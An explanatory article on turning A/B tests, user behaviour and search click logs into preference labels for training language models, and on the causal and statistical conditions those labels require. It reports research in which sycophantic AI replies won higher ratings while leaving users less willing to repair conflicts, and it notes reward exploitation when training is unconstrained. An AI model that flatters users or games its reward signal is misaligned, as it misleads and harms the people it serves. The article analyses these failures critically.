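# Turning A/B tests and user behaviour into preference labels: when the labels are causally valid

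## What a preference label claims, and what outcome data must satisfy to support it

A preference label is a record that ranks one text above another for a given prompt or context. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, on large collections of these labels so that the models produce more of what people favour. They usually get a label by showing someone two texts and asking which is better. Companies that run websites and chatbots also record outcomes, meaning what users did after seeing a text, such as whether they clicked, bought something, left a rating or came back the next day. A company can turn these outcomes into preference labels cheaply and in enormous numbers. Doing so assumes that the text caused a difference in behaviour, but the difference may have another cause, such as who saw each text or when they saw it.

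### One label from two click rates

From 2013 to 2015, the news site Upworthy ran A/B tests on its headlines. An A/B test shows different versions to different users and compares their outcomes. Each version, together with the users who received it, is called an arm. The test supports causal claims only if chance alone decides who sees which version. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reproduces one pair of headlines from these tests, shown with the same article and image. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." drew clicks on 1.20% of its showings, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew clicks on 0.27%. The resulting preference label is that, for this article, the "She says" headline beats the "Batman" headline.

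Some A/B tests yield no preference label. From each experiment, Jung and An took the pair of headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, among those that shared an image and a lead paragraph. They kept the pair only if the difference was significant at the 5% level. In the later period, which they held out for testing, 2,892 of 4,305 experiments had such a pair, so about a third gave no label.

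The label also records only the direction of the difference, not its size. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports another Upworthy test in which one version got 120 clicks from 4,155 showings and the other got 41 from 4,080. The winner's click rate was roughly three times the loser's, compared with more than four times in the superhero pair, but each test is recorded as one win. Dropping the size seems to reduce accuracy only modestly in practice, at least for clearly separated pairs. When Jung and An trained a model on wins and losses instead of the full counts, the share of test pairs whose winner it predicted correctly fell by 1.9 percentage points, from 87.4%.

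A preference label must compare variants from the same experiment. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that turns experiments on advertising text into preference labels. The system extracts ordered pairs ("A outperformed B") within each randomised experiment. It never compares raw click rates between experiments, because the audience, season, placement and campaign aim all shift the baseline. For example, a headline with a 2% click rate in March is not necessarily better than one with a 1% click rate in August on a different story.

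### How labels train a model

The standard way to use such pairs starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns scores into probabilities of winning. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of text A. Then

P(A beats B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 82%. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to the score of every text for a prompt leaves the probabilities as they were. This suits labels from A/B tests, because the general appeal of an article adds to all its headlines alike and so drops out.

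A reward model is a network that learns these scores from labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. Training minimises the average over all labels of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.20 when the winner leads by 1.5 and 1.70 when it trails by 1.5, so the labels that the current scores get wrong have the most influence on training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies and the reward model scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the language model to raise the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting version. Without the penalty, the language model can start producing text that the reward model doesn't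 score reliably.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It replaces the score in the loss above with β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], where π is the model in training and π₀ is its starting version. Training on each label then directly raises the probability of the winning text relative to the losing one.

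Some developers use outcomes without forming pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) selects training examples for a production chatbot using models that predict whether a user will continue the chat or give a thumbs-up. The calculations in all of these procedures ignore what caused a label or signal. If a headline won because it ran at a busier hour, its label has the same weight in the loss as if it had won because of its wording.

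### What a rater sees and what a user sees

The Bradley–Terry formula describes somebody choosing between two texts, which is what hired raters do. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, human labellers see both answers and say which they prefer. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 participants from 52 countries each typed a prompt, read replies from four models side by side and picked the one they liked most, so one person compared all four replies.

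In an outcome test, each user sees only one text and either clicks or doesn't, and the analyst compares the two groups' responses afterwards. Jung and An note that their data describe how an audience responded in aggregate, not how any individual did. The superhero label therefore summarises the behaviour of two groups rather than recording anyone's preference in the ordinary sense. It supports a comparison of the texts only if the groups were alike in everything except the text they saw.

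Rater labels are not always safer than behavioural data. Raters give opinions in an artificial setting, while readers click of their own accord, and the two can differ, since people may dislike click-bait and click on it anyway. Rater labels also have causal problems. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a case where the people who judge the replies also wrote the prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and like the jargon. A reward model trained on their choices without a record of who judged may then score jargon highly for everyone. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both which text a person saw and how they responded to it.

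### Potential outcomes

The two groups of users stand in for two potential outcomes that statisticians define for each user. Y(A) is the outcome that would follow if the user saw text A, and Y(B) is the outcome that would follow if the same user saw text B. For clicks, each is 1 or 0. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this notation to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin's extension of it in 1974. The effect on a user of seeing text A rather than text B is Y(A) − Y(B), which nobody can observe because the user sees only one of the texts.

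Averages can still be estimated, though. The usual target is the average effect, E[Y(A) − Y(B)], where E is the mean over a stated population. Such a target is called an estimand, the exact quantity a comparison is meant to measure, including the population and period it covers. For the superhero pair, the estimate is 1.20% − 0.27% = 0.93 percentage points, or about nine extra clicks per thousand showings.

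The argument that carries two separate groups to this one average is short. Among users who saw A, the recorded outcome is simply their Y(A). If those users are a fair sample of everyone, their average Y(A) is also the average for the whole population. The same holds for B. So

E[Y | saw A] − E[Y | saw B] = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)] = E[Y(A) − Y(B)].

Each step leans on a condition, and there are four of them.

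### Four conditions for reading the difference as an effect

Assignment must be independent of the potential outcomes, meaning that whatever decides who sees which text must have no connection with how those people would respond to either one. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. A company sends harder queries to its larger model, which then looks worse than the small one in the logs. Such failures can reverse a comparison. In a medical dataset discussed in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), yet less often overall (78% against 83%). This happened because patients with large stones, who do worse under either treatment, had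 mostly received the surgery. A preference label records only which option is better, so a label based on the overall figures would be entirely wrong.

Random assignment ensures this independence by design, which is the reason to run a test instead of mining a log. Without random assignment, an analyst can still compare similar cases, such as small stones with small stones, but this adjusts only for recorded confounders.

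The comparison also needs overlap, which means that every text being compared must have had a real chance of appearing in each context of interest. If a formal tone appears only in replies to work-related prompts, the log holds no information on how users would respond to formality in a casual chat. Randomisation guarantees overlap between two headlines in a single test, but overlap becomes hard to achieve once the labels train a reward model, which must score texts that no user has seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a preference dataset covers a tiny part of all possible prompts and replies, often with one judgement for each pair. Generalising beyond the dataset requires assuming that a manageable set of features, such as length, tone and correctness, accounts for the whole effect, and that the data contain those features in all their combinations. This is a strong assumption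 for natural language, and a test of two headlines does not check it.

Each arm must contain one well-defined version. If an arm holds "the friendlier reply" and an engineer changes the wording halfway through the test, Y(A) refers to two different texts. An arm can also be well defined but wrongly described. Upworthy often tested packages that combined a headline with an image, and a difference between two packages may be causal without being an effect of the headline. Jung and An avoid this mistake by comparing only headlines that appeared with the same image and lead paragraph.

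Finally, one user's arm must not influence another user's outcome. In the textbook's example, a person who never saw a Facebook advertisement becomes more likely to buy because their friends saw it. In an A/B test, that person may be in the other arm, which is then wrongly credited with the purchase. Statisticians often combine this condition with the requirement that each treatment have only one version, and call the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption.

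More data does not reduce any of these failures. It does reduce sampling noise, which is why a significance test on thousands of showings is useful, but running a biased comparison on ten times as many users only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long replies, where collecting more judgements only makes the biased estimate more precise.

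The four conditions also assume that the log holds an outcome for everyone. A headline test meets this assumption because a showing without a click counts as a zero, but a chatbot log may not. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists two problems with using clicks, copies and skips as training signals: there are no definite negatives, and replies differ in how likely they are to provoke any feedback. A reply that nobody copied may have been bad, or it may have been a good joke that people enjoyed but had no reason to copy. Treating silence as dislike therefore introduces selection bias, which is error that arises when the recorded outcomes come from a non-random part of the events of interest.

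### Three things the label might mean

Even if every condition holds for the superhero pair, people who use the label may take it to mean that the winning headline raised clicks among Upworthy's visitors, that most users prefer it, or that it is better for them. Each of these claims needs more support than the one before.

The four conditions, with enough showings, are sufficient to support the claim that A raised this metric in this population, which is what the experiment was built to test. The population here was Upworthy's readers, who came mostly through social feeds to a single English-language publisher. Using the label to train a general chatbot extends the claim to other people, other years and other kinds of text, which the randomisation at Upworthy does not justify.

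"Most users prefer A" is a claim about how each person would have responded to both texts, but an experiment shows only one response per person. Wang, Richardson and Robins note that quantities that depend on how the two potential outcomes are related within individuals cannot be recovered from the observed data, even in a randomised trial, without further assumptions. The superhero figures fall far short of supporting such a claim. If we take the click rates at face value and count each showing as one visitor, at most 1.47% of visitors would have clicked on one headline and not the other. At least 98.5% would have done the same thing either way, and nearly all of them would not have clicked. The visitors who would click only on the winner outnumber those who would click only on the loser by 0.93 percentage points, but the test does not determine the size of either group. When outcomes come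 in amounts, such as money spent, a few large gains can also outweigh many small losses in the average. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) addresses whether a unit would fare better under treatment, rather than how far the averages differ. Even if we knew how every visitor would respond to both headlines, we would still not know whether a click expresses a preference.

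The label "A is better for users" makes a claim about users' welfare, which the metric may not track. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their mathematical model, an impulsive part of the user reacts to each item as it comes, while a forward-looking part decides whether the visit is worth it. Changes that lengthen visits can leave the user better or worse off, depending on which part is choosing, and the two cases are hard to tell apart even with detailed A/B tests of behaviour. Because this result comes from a model, it shows only that the problem is possible.

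*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies, with 1,604 participants in all, on advice about conflicts between people. Some participants received sycophantic replies, which endorsed what the user had done, and others received replies that did not. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both studies and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. The sycophantic replies also left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the study with hypothetical disputes and by 10% in the one where participants discussed a conflict of their own. These are stated intentions from short encounters, so they are weak evidence of how anyone's relationships turned out. But a company that scored this comparison on ratings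 or willingness to return would label the sycophantic reply as preferred, and that label could meet all four conditions even if the reply was worse for the user.

Asking people directly does not solve this problem. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on ratings people gave after reading replies. The models became more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and participants preferred them to the generic model. Supporting a claim about users' welfare requires measuring how users fare, separately from the click or the rating, and for long enough for harm to appear.

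## A constructed A/B test: what the winning arm does and does not show

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that helps people set up a new internet router. It tests two replies to the same question and counts a success when the user gets online within an hour. It assigns the replies at random, no user affects another, and the log records an outcome for everybody, so all the conditions for a causal reading hold. The test is also large enough that sampling noise is negligible. Reply A succeeds for 60% of users and reply B for 50%, so the company records the label "A beats B". The label is correct about averages, but it doesn't show how many people A helps or whether A harms anyone.

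### How many users A helps

Every user belongs to one of four types: those who succeed with either reply, with neither, only with A, or only with B. Write c for the share who succeed with either. Then 60% − c succeed only with A, and 50% − c succeed only with B. The share c can't be above 50%, because only 50% succeed with B at all. It can't be below 10%, because groups of 60% and 50% add up to 110% and so must overlap by at least 10%. Putting these two limits into the formulas gives

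10% ≤ share who succeed only with A ≤ 50%,

0% ≤ share who succeed only with B ≤ 40%.

The company would see the same success rates at either extreme, whether A helps 10% of users and harms nobody or helps 50% and harms 40%.

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives them for A/B tests and proves that they are sharp, meaning that every value in the range fits some population that would produce exactly the same data. Collecting more data therefore can't narrow the range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes that even a randomised trial doesn't pair up one person's two outcomes. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the ends of the range require rather extreme populations. If success with A were unrelated to success with B, 30% of users would succeed only with A and 20% only with B. In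 practice, people who are good with computers would probably succeed with either reply, which would lower both numbers, but the test can't confirm whether the outcomes are unrelated or linked in this way.

Recorded characteristics narrow the range for the share of users who would succeed only with B. Suppose half of the users read the reply on a phone and half on a laptop. On phones, 90% succeed with A and 60% with B, while on laptops 30% succeed with A and 40% with B. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. Among phone users, at most 10% can succeed only with B, because only 10% fail with A. Among laptop users, the share is at least 10%, because B's success rate is 10 points higher, and at most 40%, because only 40% succeed with B. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 5% to 25%, instead of 0% to 40%. The company now knows that at least 5% of users would succeed with B but not with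 A, which the overall figures could not show. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single value only if, within every group of similar users, at least one of the replies always produces the same result, which hardly ever happens.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the label still has some meaning for individuals. Whatever c is, the share of users who succeed only with A is 10 percentage points larger than the share who succeed only with B. Among users whose outcome depends on the arm, between 56% and 100% are therefore better off with A. The average and the majority agree in this case, but they can disagree when the outcome is an amount.

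### When the average winner loses with most users

Suppose the company now measures time saved. Reply A includes a long list of troubleshooting steps. It saves 60 minutes for the 10% of users whose router has a fault and adds two minutes of reading for the other 90%. The average effect is 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 2 = +4.2 minutes, so A wins the test, although nine users in ten would have been better off with B.

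The label may be right here. Someone who doesn't yet know whether their router has a fault might accept two minutes of reading to avoid the risk of losing an hour. But the result depends on how the company counts minutes. If it credits no more than 15 minutes to any one user, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the metric, the average becomes 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and the label reverses.

A company that wants to know which arm most users would be better off with might compare every user in one arm with every user in the other and count how often each arm does better. Medical researchers use this comparison, known as the win ratio, for outcomes that differ in severity, such as death, stroke and hospital admission. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) shows that it can favour the arm that is worse for most users. Suppose two-thirds of users score 3 with A and 2 with B, and the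 rest score 1 with A and 4 with B, so A is better for two-thirds of users. A random user of A beats a random user of B only if both come from the larger group, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. B therefore wins 56% of the comparisons. Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox.

Even and Josse propose comparing each user with a similar user from the other arm instead. If the company had recorded which group each user belonged to, this would give the right answer, two-thirds. In general, it recovers the share of people who are better off with A only if, among users with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome under A is unrelated to the outcome under B. Even and Josse call that assumption strong.

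With three texts, majorities may not even produce a ranking. Take three equally large groups of users with these outcomes:

| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each text averages 2. Groups 1 and 3 do better with A than with B, groups 1 and 2 do better with B than with C, and groups 2 and 3 do better with C than with A. So a two-thirds majority favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. A Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. Trained on equal numbers of these majority judgements, the model gives all three texts the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, because each text wins half of its comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that pooling users with different tastes amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each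 text by how often it wins across all its comparisons.

An A/B test would not detect the cycle. In each arm a third of the users score 1, a third score 2 and a third score 3, so the three arms look identical unless the company has recorded the groups.

In other cases the arms' results alone are enough to establish a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example with three options for tuberculosis and six outcomes, scored from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects. Without treatment, a sixth of patients score 1 and the rest score 4. On strong antibiotics, half score 2 and half score 5. On weak antibiotics, five-sixths score 3 and one-sixth score 6. All three options average 3.5. The bounds show that at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least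 two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who started with no treatment and followed the pairwise comparisons would switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that decisions should rest on average utility, which gives every option a single number and so can't produce a cycle. This suits preference training, since a reward model also gives every text a single number. But someone must choose the scale. In the tuberculosis example, the averages are equal only because the step from death to drug-resistant disease counts the same as the step from a cure with side effects to a cure without them. A label based on averages depends on such choices, and a company that uses minutes or dollars as its scale has made them too, perhaps without noticing.

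### The chance that the label points the right way

Real tests are finite, so the arm with the higher average may not be the better one. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 5.5% and 5.0%, and each gets n views. One view counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. The observed rate over n views has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two arms are independent, so their variances add, and the observed difference varies around the true difference Δ with a standard deviation of about √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the average of the two rates. The label is correct when the observed difference has the same sign as Δ. For large n, the chance of this is about

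Φ(|Δ| / √(2p(1 − p)/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With 1,000 views per arm, the standard deviation of the observed difference is 1.0 percentage point, twice the true difference. The chance of a correct label is then Φ(0.5), or about 69%. It rises to 94% with 10,000 views per arm and above 99.9% with 50,000.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies the same formula to the choice of which version a company should launch. It multiplies the chance of picking the worse arm by the size of the difference to get the expected regret, the average loss from launching the wrong version. At 1,000 views this is 31% of half a point, or about 0.15 points. The loss is small because mistakes happen mostly when the versions are nearly equal. These mistakes matter more when training on labels, because a wrong label about two nearly equal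 headlines has the same weight as a right one about two very different headlines.

Keeping only statistically significant results removes nearly all of the wrong labels in small tests like this one, but also about nine in ten of the right ones. In the example with 1,000 views, only about 8% of tests would reach significance at the 5% level, and about 9% of those would still favour the worse headline.

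Some pairs have no real difference, so no label for them is correct. Berman and colleagues calibrated a simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform, and set the share of arms with no effect at 82%. In a hundred two-arm tests with that share, about four of the 82 null tests would pass a 5% significance filter by chance, along with about 14 of the other 18 if each had an 80% chance of detecting its effect. More than a fifth of the resulting labels would prefer one text over another that performs equally well.

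### Why larger tests widen the reward gap

A hard label records a win as certain, whether the evidence was strong or weak. This affects the size of the scores that a reward model learns. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show, the difference in reward between two texts equals the log-odds of the label, ln[q/(1 − q)], where q is the probability that the first text wins. If q is the chance that a test comes out in A's favour, it depends on the number of views. Suppose the company repeats the headline test many times and trains on all the resulting labels:

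| Views per arm | Share of labels favouring the better headline | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | 99.98% | 8.5 |

The headlines and their click rates are the same in every row. The gap grows tenfold because the tests get larger. Measured directly, the log-odds of a click on the two headlines differ by only 0.10.

Most companies test a pair once, which makes the problem worse. A single hard label sets q to 1, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, never reaching a minimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes how the best solution under direct preference optimisation then gives the losing text a probability of zero. The penalty strength β can slow the approach to that solution but doesn't change the solution. Real networks stop short of it because they share their parameters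 among thousands of pairs and training ends early. Even so, a style that wins on a busy homepage will tend to get a larger score than one that wins by the same margin in a small newsletter.

The number of views can also change how far training moves the language model from its starting version. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that β is the strength of the penalty for leaving that version, divided by the scale of the noise in the labels. A team that doubles its traffic per test gets less noisy labels. If it keeps β unchanged, it effectively weakens the penalty, and the model moves further even though users respond to the texts exactly as before.

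### Remedies and their costs

A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability q. The loss becomes −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap), which is lowest where σ(gap) = q. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes how, in direct preference optimisation, training with hard labels pushes the fitted preference towards 1, whereas training with soft labels stops at q. Soft labels usually require collecting several votes on each pair or querying an automated judge several times, but an A/B test already supplies the counts.

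Deciding what q should mean is difficult. It could be the probability that A is truly better, given the data, but that probability also rises towards 1 as the test grows, so q would still depend on sample size. If the company assumed nothing beforehand about likely effects, a test that measured exactly the true half-point difference would give q = 69% at 1,000 views and over 99.9% at 50,000.

A better label is the probability that, if one view is drawn from each arm and exactly one of them led to a click, it was the view of A. With click rates of 5.5% and 5.0%, this is 52.5% at any sample size, and the fitted gap is the correct 0.10. But labels so close to 50% provide little training signal. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* multiplies the score difference inside the loss by 2q − 1, which is 0.05 here, and compensates with a larger β. In the paper's experiments, this worked better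 than ordinary soft labels when most labels were only moderately confident, although those labels came from an AI judge, not from users' behaviour.

Weighting by precision keeps the hard labels but gives more weight to those from larger or less noisy tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a related scheme that multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two answers are in quality. Weights help when labels conflict, because the more reliable labels then have more influence on the network. But the target gap for a hard label is still infinite, and pages with heavy traffic get most of the weight, even though their readers may differ from those of other pages.

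Under a minimum-effect rule, the company makes a label only if the difference exceeds, say, half a percentage point. The rule is simple to explain, but it works badly when applied to the observed difference. At 1,000 views per arm, about 61% of pairs with identical true click rates of 5% would pass by chance. The company should instead apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, which requires much larger tests and discards the small differences that make up most of the data.

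Regression doesn't use preference labels. The reward model learns to predict the estimated effect by minimising the squared error between r(x, A) − r(x, B) and the measured difference, with less weight on noisier tests. The fitted gap then has the units of the metric and doesn't grow with the number of views. But every experiment must use a comparable scale. A half-point difference in click rate may mean something quite different on a homepage than in an email, and effects on clicks can't go into the same regression as effects on purchases without a way to convert one into the other.

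*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use measures of preference strength that are comparable only locally. Human raters tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but their usual speeds differ, so the method ranks comparisons by response time within each rater and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. In synthetic tests, it needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A company could do the same with effect sizes from A/B tests, ranking them only within one placement and season, though noise from small tests would still affect the ranking.

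If all the tests share one metric, regression or the soft label based on single views seems best, because both remove the dependence on sample size. Hard labels may be good enough for a company that needs only the order of two texts. Jung and An lost only a little accuracy when they replaced full counts with wins and losses, which suggests the same, but they measured only whether the model predicted the right winner, so they could not have detected distorted gaps between texts.

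### The winner's curse

A company that keeps only its significant winners will overestimate their effects, which is another problem for any remedy that uses effect size. In the headline test with 1,000 views per arm, a difference must reach almost 2.0 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The true difference is 0.5 points, so every significant result either has the wrong sign or overstates the difference by a factor of about four or more. Among significant results that favour the better headline, the average measured difference is 2.4 points. At 50,000 views per arm, the exaggeration almost disappears because nearly every test is significant.

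Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can occur without a significance test. If two headlines both have a true click rate of 5% and each gets 1,000 views, the one with more clicks will show a rate of about 5.4% on average, because the company picked the higher number. Jung and An selected the superhero headlines from Upworthy in both ways, so the measured gap of 0.93 points between them is probably larger than the true gap.

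The winner's curse also accumulates across tests. *MUSE* (2025) describes 2018 work by Lee and Shen on companies that overstate their total progress by adding up the estimated effects of their statistically significant experiments. A training set that contains only pairs from significant tests has the same bias, and a reward model that learns effect sizes from it will overestimate the effects of wording changes.

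One correction is to split the data, using half of the views to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its effect, so that luck in the first half doesn't bias the estimate. But picking from half the data leads to more wrong picks. In the headline example, the chance of choosing the better text falls from 69% to 64%. Berman and colleagues find that no correction is best for every purpose, and that comparing the plain averages on all the data works best for choosing the better arm. A company that needs only the direction of a label should therefore use the uncorrected averages, while corrections matter if training also uses the size of the effect.

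Shrinkage is usually the more practical correction. It pulls every estimate towards zero, and pulls hardest on the noisiest:

corrected effect = observed effect × τ / (τ + s²),

where s is the standard error of the test and τ is the variance of true effects across the company's past experiments. Suppose true differences between headlines have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so τ = 0.25. With 1,000 views per arm s² is about 1, and the factor is 0.2. The inflated average of 2.4 points shrinks to 0.48, close to the truth. With 50,000 views, the factor is 0.93 and the estimate hardly changes.

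Shrinkage towards zero never reverses a label, because the factor is positive, but it lowers the confidence the label deserves. Taken at face value, an observed difference of 2.4 points at 1,000 views suggests a 99% chance that the winner is truly better. After accounting for how little most headlines differ, the chance is about 86%, which is the better value for any soft label that expresses confidence in the direction.

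The formula can shrink too much when a few true effects are far larger than the rest. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this at Meta by replacing τ with (observed effect² + τ)/4, so that very large observed effects keep most of their size. But in the headline example this would reduce 2.4 points only to 1.4, still nearly three times the true effect. In their simulations, the simple formula did best when true effects followed the bell curve it assumes. With a few very large effects in the mix, it could do worse than no correction.

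The hybrid version was more accurate on real experiments. Mudd and colleagues collected 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated with exactly the same change on a separate, later sample. Each involved about 940 units, some of which may have been clusters of users. They compared each estimate from the first test with the result of the second. Simple shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% relative to the uncorrected estimates, and the hybrid version reduced it by 21%. The repeat tests contain noise that no method could have predicted, so the improvement relative to the true effects was probably larger. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports that, in experiments with many arms, shrinkage also improved the robustness of step-by-step decisions about which arms to keep testing.

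Shrinkage needs a full record of past tests, including the failures, because τ describes all the effects a company produces. Mudd and colleagues also point out that shrinkage with a well-calibrated τ accounts for selection when a company tests many different changes once each, but that a company that tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the runs that pass needs an explicit correction for the runs it dropped. A team that reruns a headline until it wins and then records one label needs this correction.

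## Search engine clicks: preferences inferred from what users happened to look at

In the examples so far, randomly chosen users saw each text. Researchers can also collect preference labels without an experiment, from a search engine's ordinary click logs. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, gave the simple rule that a user who clicks on a result prefers it to every higher-ranked result they left unclicked.

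In Joachims' example, a user searches for "support vector machine", a machine-learning method, and clicks on the first, third and seventh of ten links. The rule produces five labels: link 3 is preferred to link 2, and link 7 is preferred to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Links 8 to 10 appear in no label because the user may not have seen them. The rule assumes that people read from the top down, so a user who clicked on link 3 had already seen link 2 and passed over it.

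Joachims used these labels to train a function that scores each result for a query. Training adjusts the weights to put the preferred result of each pair ahead by a fixed margin, penalising any shortfall. The penalty resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, except that it falls to zero once the gap reaches the margin. After a couple of hundred training examples, the resulting search engine served one group of users better than Google did.

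Joachims gives evidence against the simpler approach of counting every click as a vote for the page. The evidence comes from LASER, a search engine for a university computer science department, which ran three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality. Yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently clicked on the most promising of the links they saw, whether those links were good or bad.

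### Where users look and what they trust

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) checked these assumptions by tracking people's eyes. Students used Google to answer ten questions, such as finding a particular home page or the tallest mountain in New York. The first phase produced usable eye data for 29 students. In the second, which produced usable data for 16 more, the researchers secretly changed the order of some results. Some students saw Google's order, some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole page reversed. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

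People mostly read downwards. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time.

The first two results got almost equal attention, but the first got far more clicks. To check whether this was because Google had put the better result first, the researchers compared the clicks with judges' ratings, looking at cases where a user clicked on only one of the two. When the judges rated the first result higher, it got 19 of 20 clicks. When they rated the second higher, the first still got 5 of 7 clicks in Google's original order and 10 of 17 when the researchers had swapped the two. The counts are small, but they suggest that users trusted the search engine's order even when it was wrong, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias.

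Clicks also depended on the other results on the page. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, users clicked on ones that the judges considered worse on average. A click therefore can't show that a result is good unless we account for its position and the results around it.

Clicks were more reliable when interpreted as relative judgments than as absolute ones. The table shows how often the labels from three rules agreed with the judges. The figures for Google's order come from the first phase, and those for the reversed order from the much smaller second phase.

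| Rule | Google's order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats unclicked results above it | 81% | 83% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked result just below it | 84% | 70% |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 67% | 29% |

Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time in the first phase, so the first rule came fairly close to the best anyone could expect. The second rule's labels always favour the higher result, which is usually the better one, and this is the only reason the rule looks slightly better with Google's order. A user who blindly clicked the first link every time would produce labels that were 62% correct under this rule. The third rule performed poorly, perhaps because users facing a bad page looked around carefully before their first click.

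The first rule works because it compares two results that the same person probably saw on the same page. Trust in the ranking also makes its labels less likely to occur, since each one requires the user to skip a higher result. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007) found that relative preferences between results from different searches were also reasonably accurate when a user had rephrased a query.

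However, the rule can only produce labels that contradict the order on the page. Suppose result A stands directly above result B in 1,000 searches. Every user looks at both, and 900 click on A while 100 click on B. The 900 clicks on A produce no label for this pair, because B is below A. The other 100 each produce the label "B beats A", so every label for this pair contradicts what nine in ten users chose. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that systems trained on such labels tend to reverse the original ranking unless engineers add further rules to prevent it. The 81% agreement with judges doesn't rule out this problem, because it covers only the labels the rule produced.

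### Correcting for results that nobody examined

A result that nobody examines can't get a click, so the ranking selects which opinions enter the log. This is a form of selection bias, much like the bias that arises when chatbot users choose whether to rate a reply. The usual correction starts from a model in which a user clicks only after examining a result:

P(click) = pₖ × r.

Here pₖ is the probability that a user examines position k, and r is the probability that a user who examines the result clicks on it. Researchers call r the result's relevance. The model assumes that the probability of examining a result depends only on its position.

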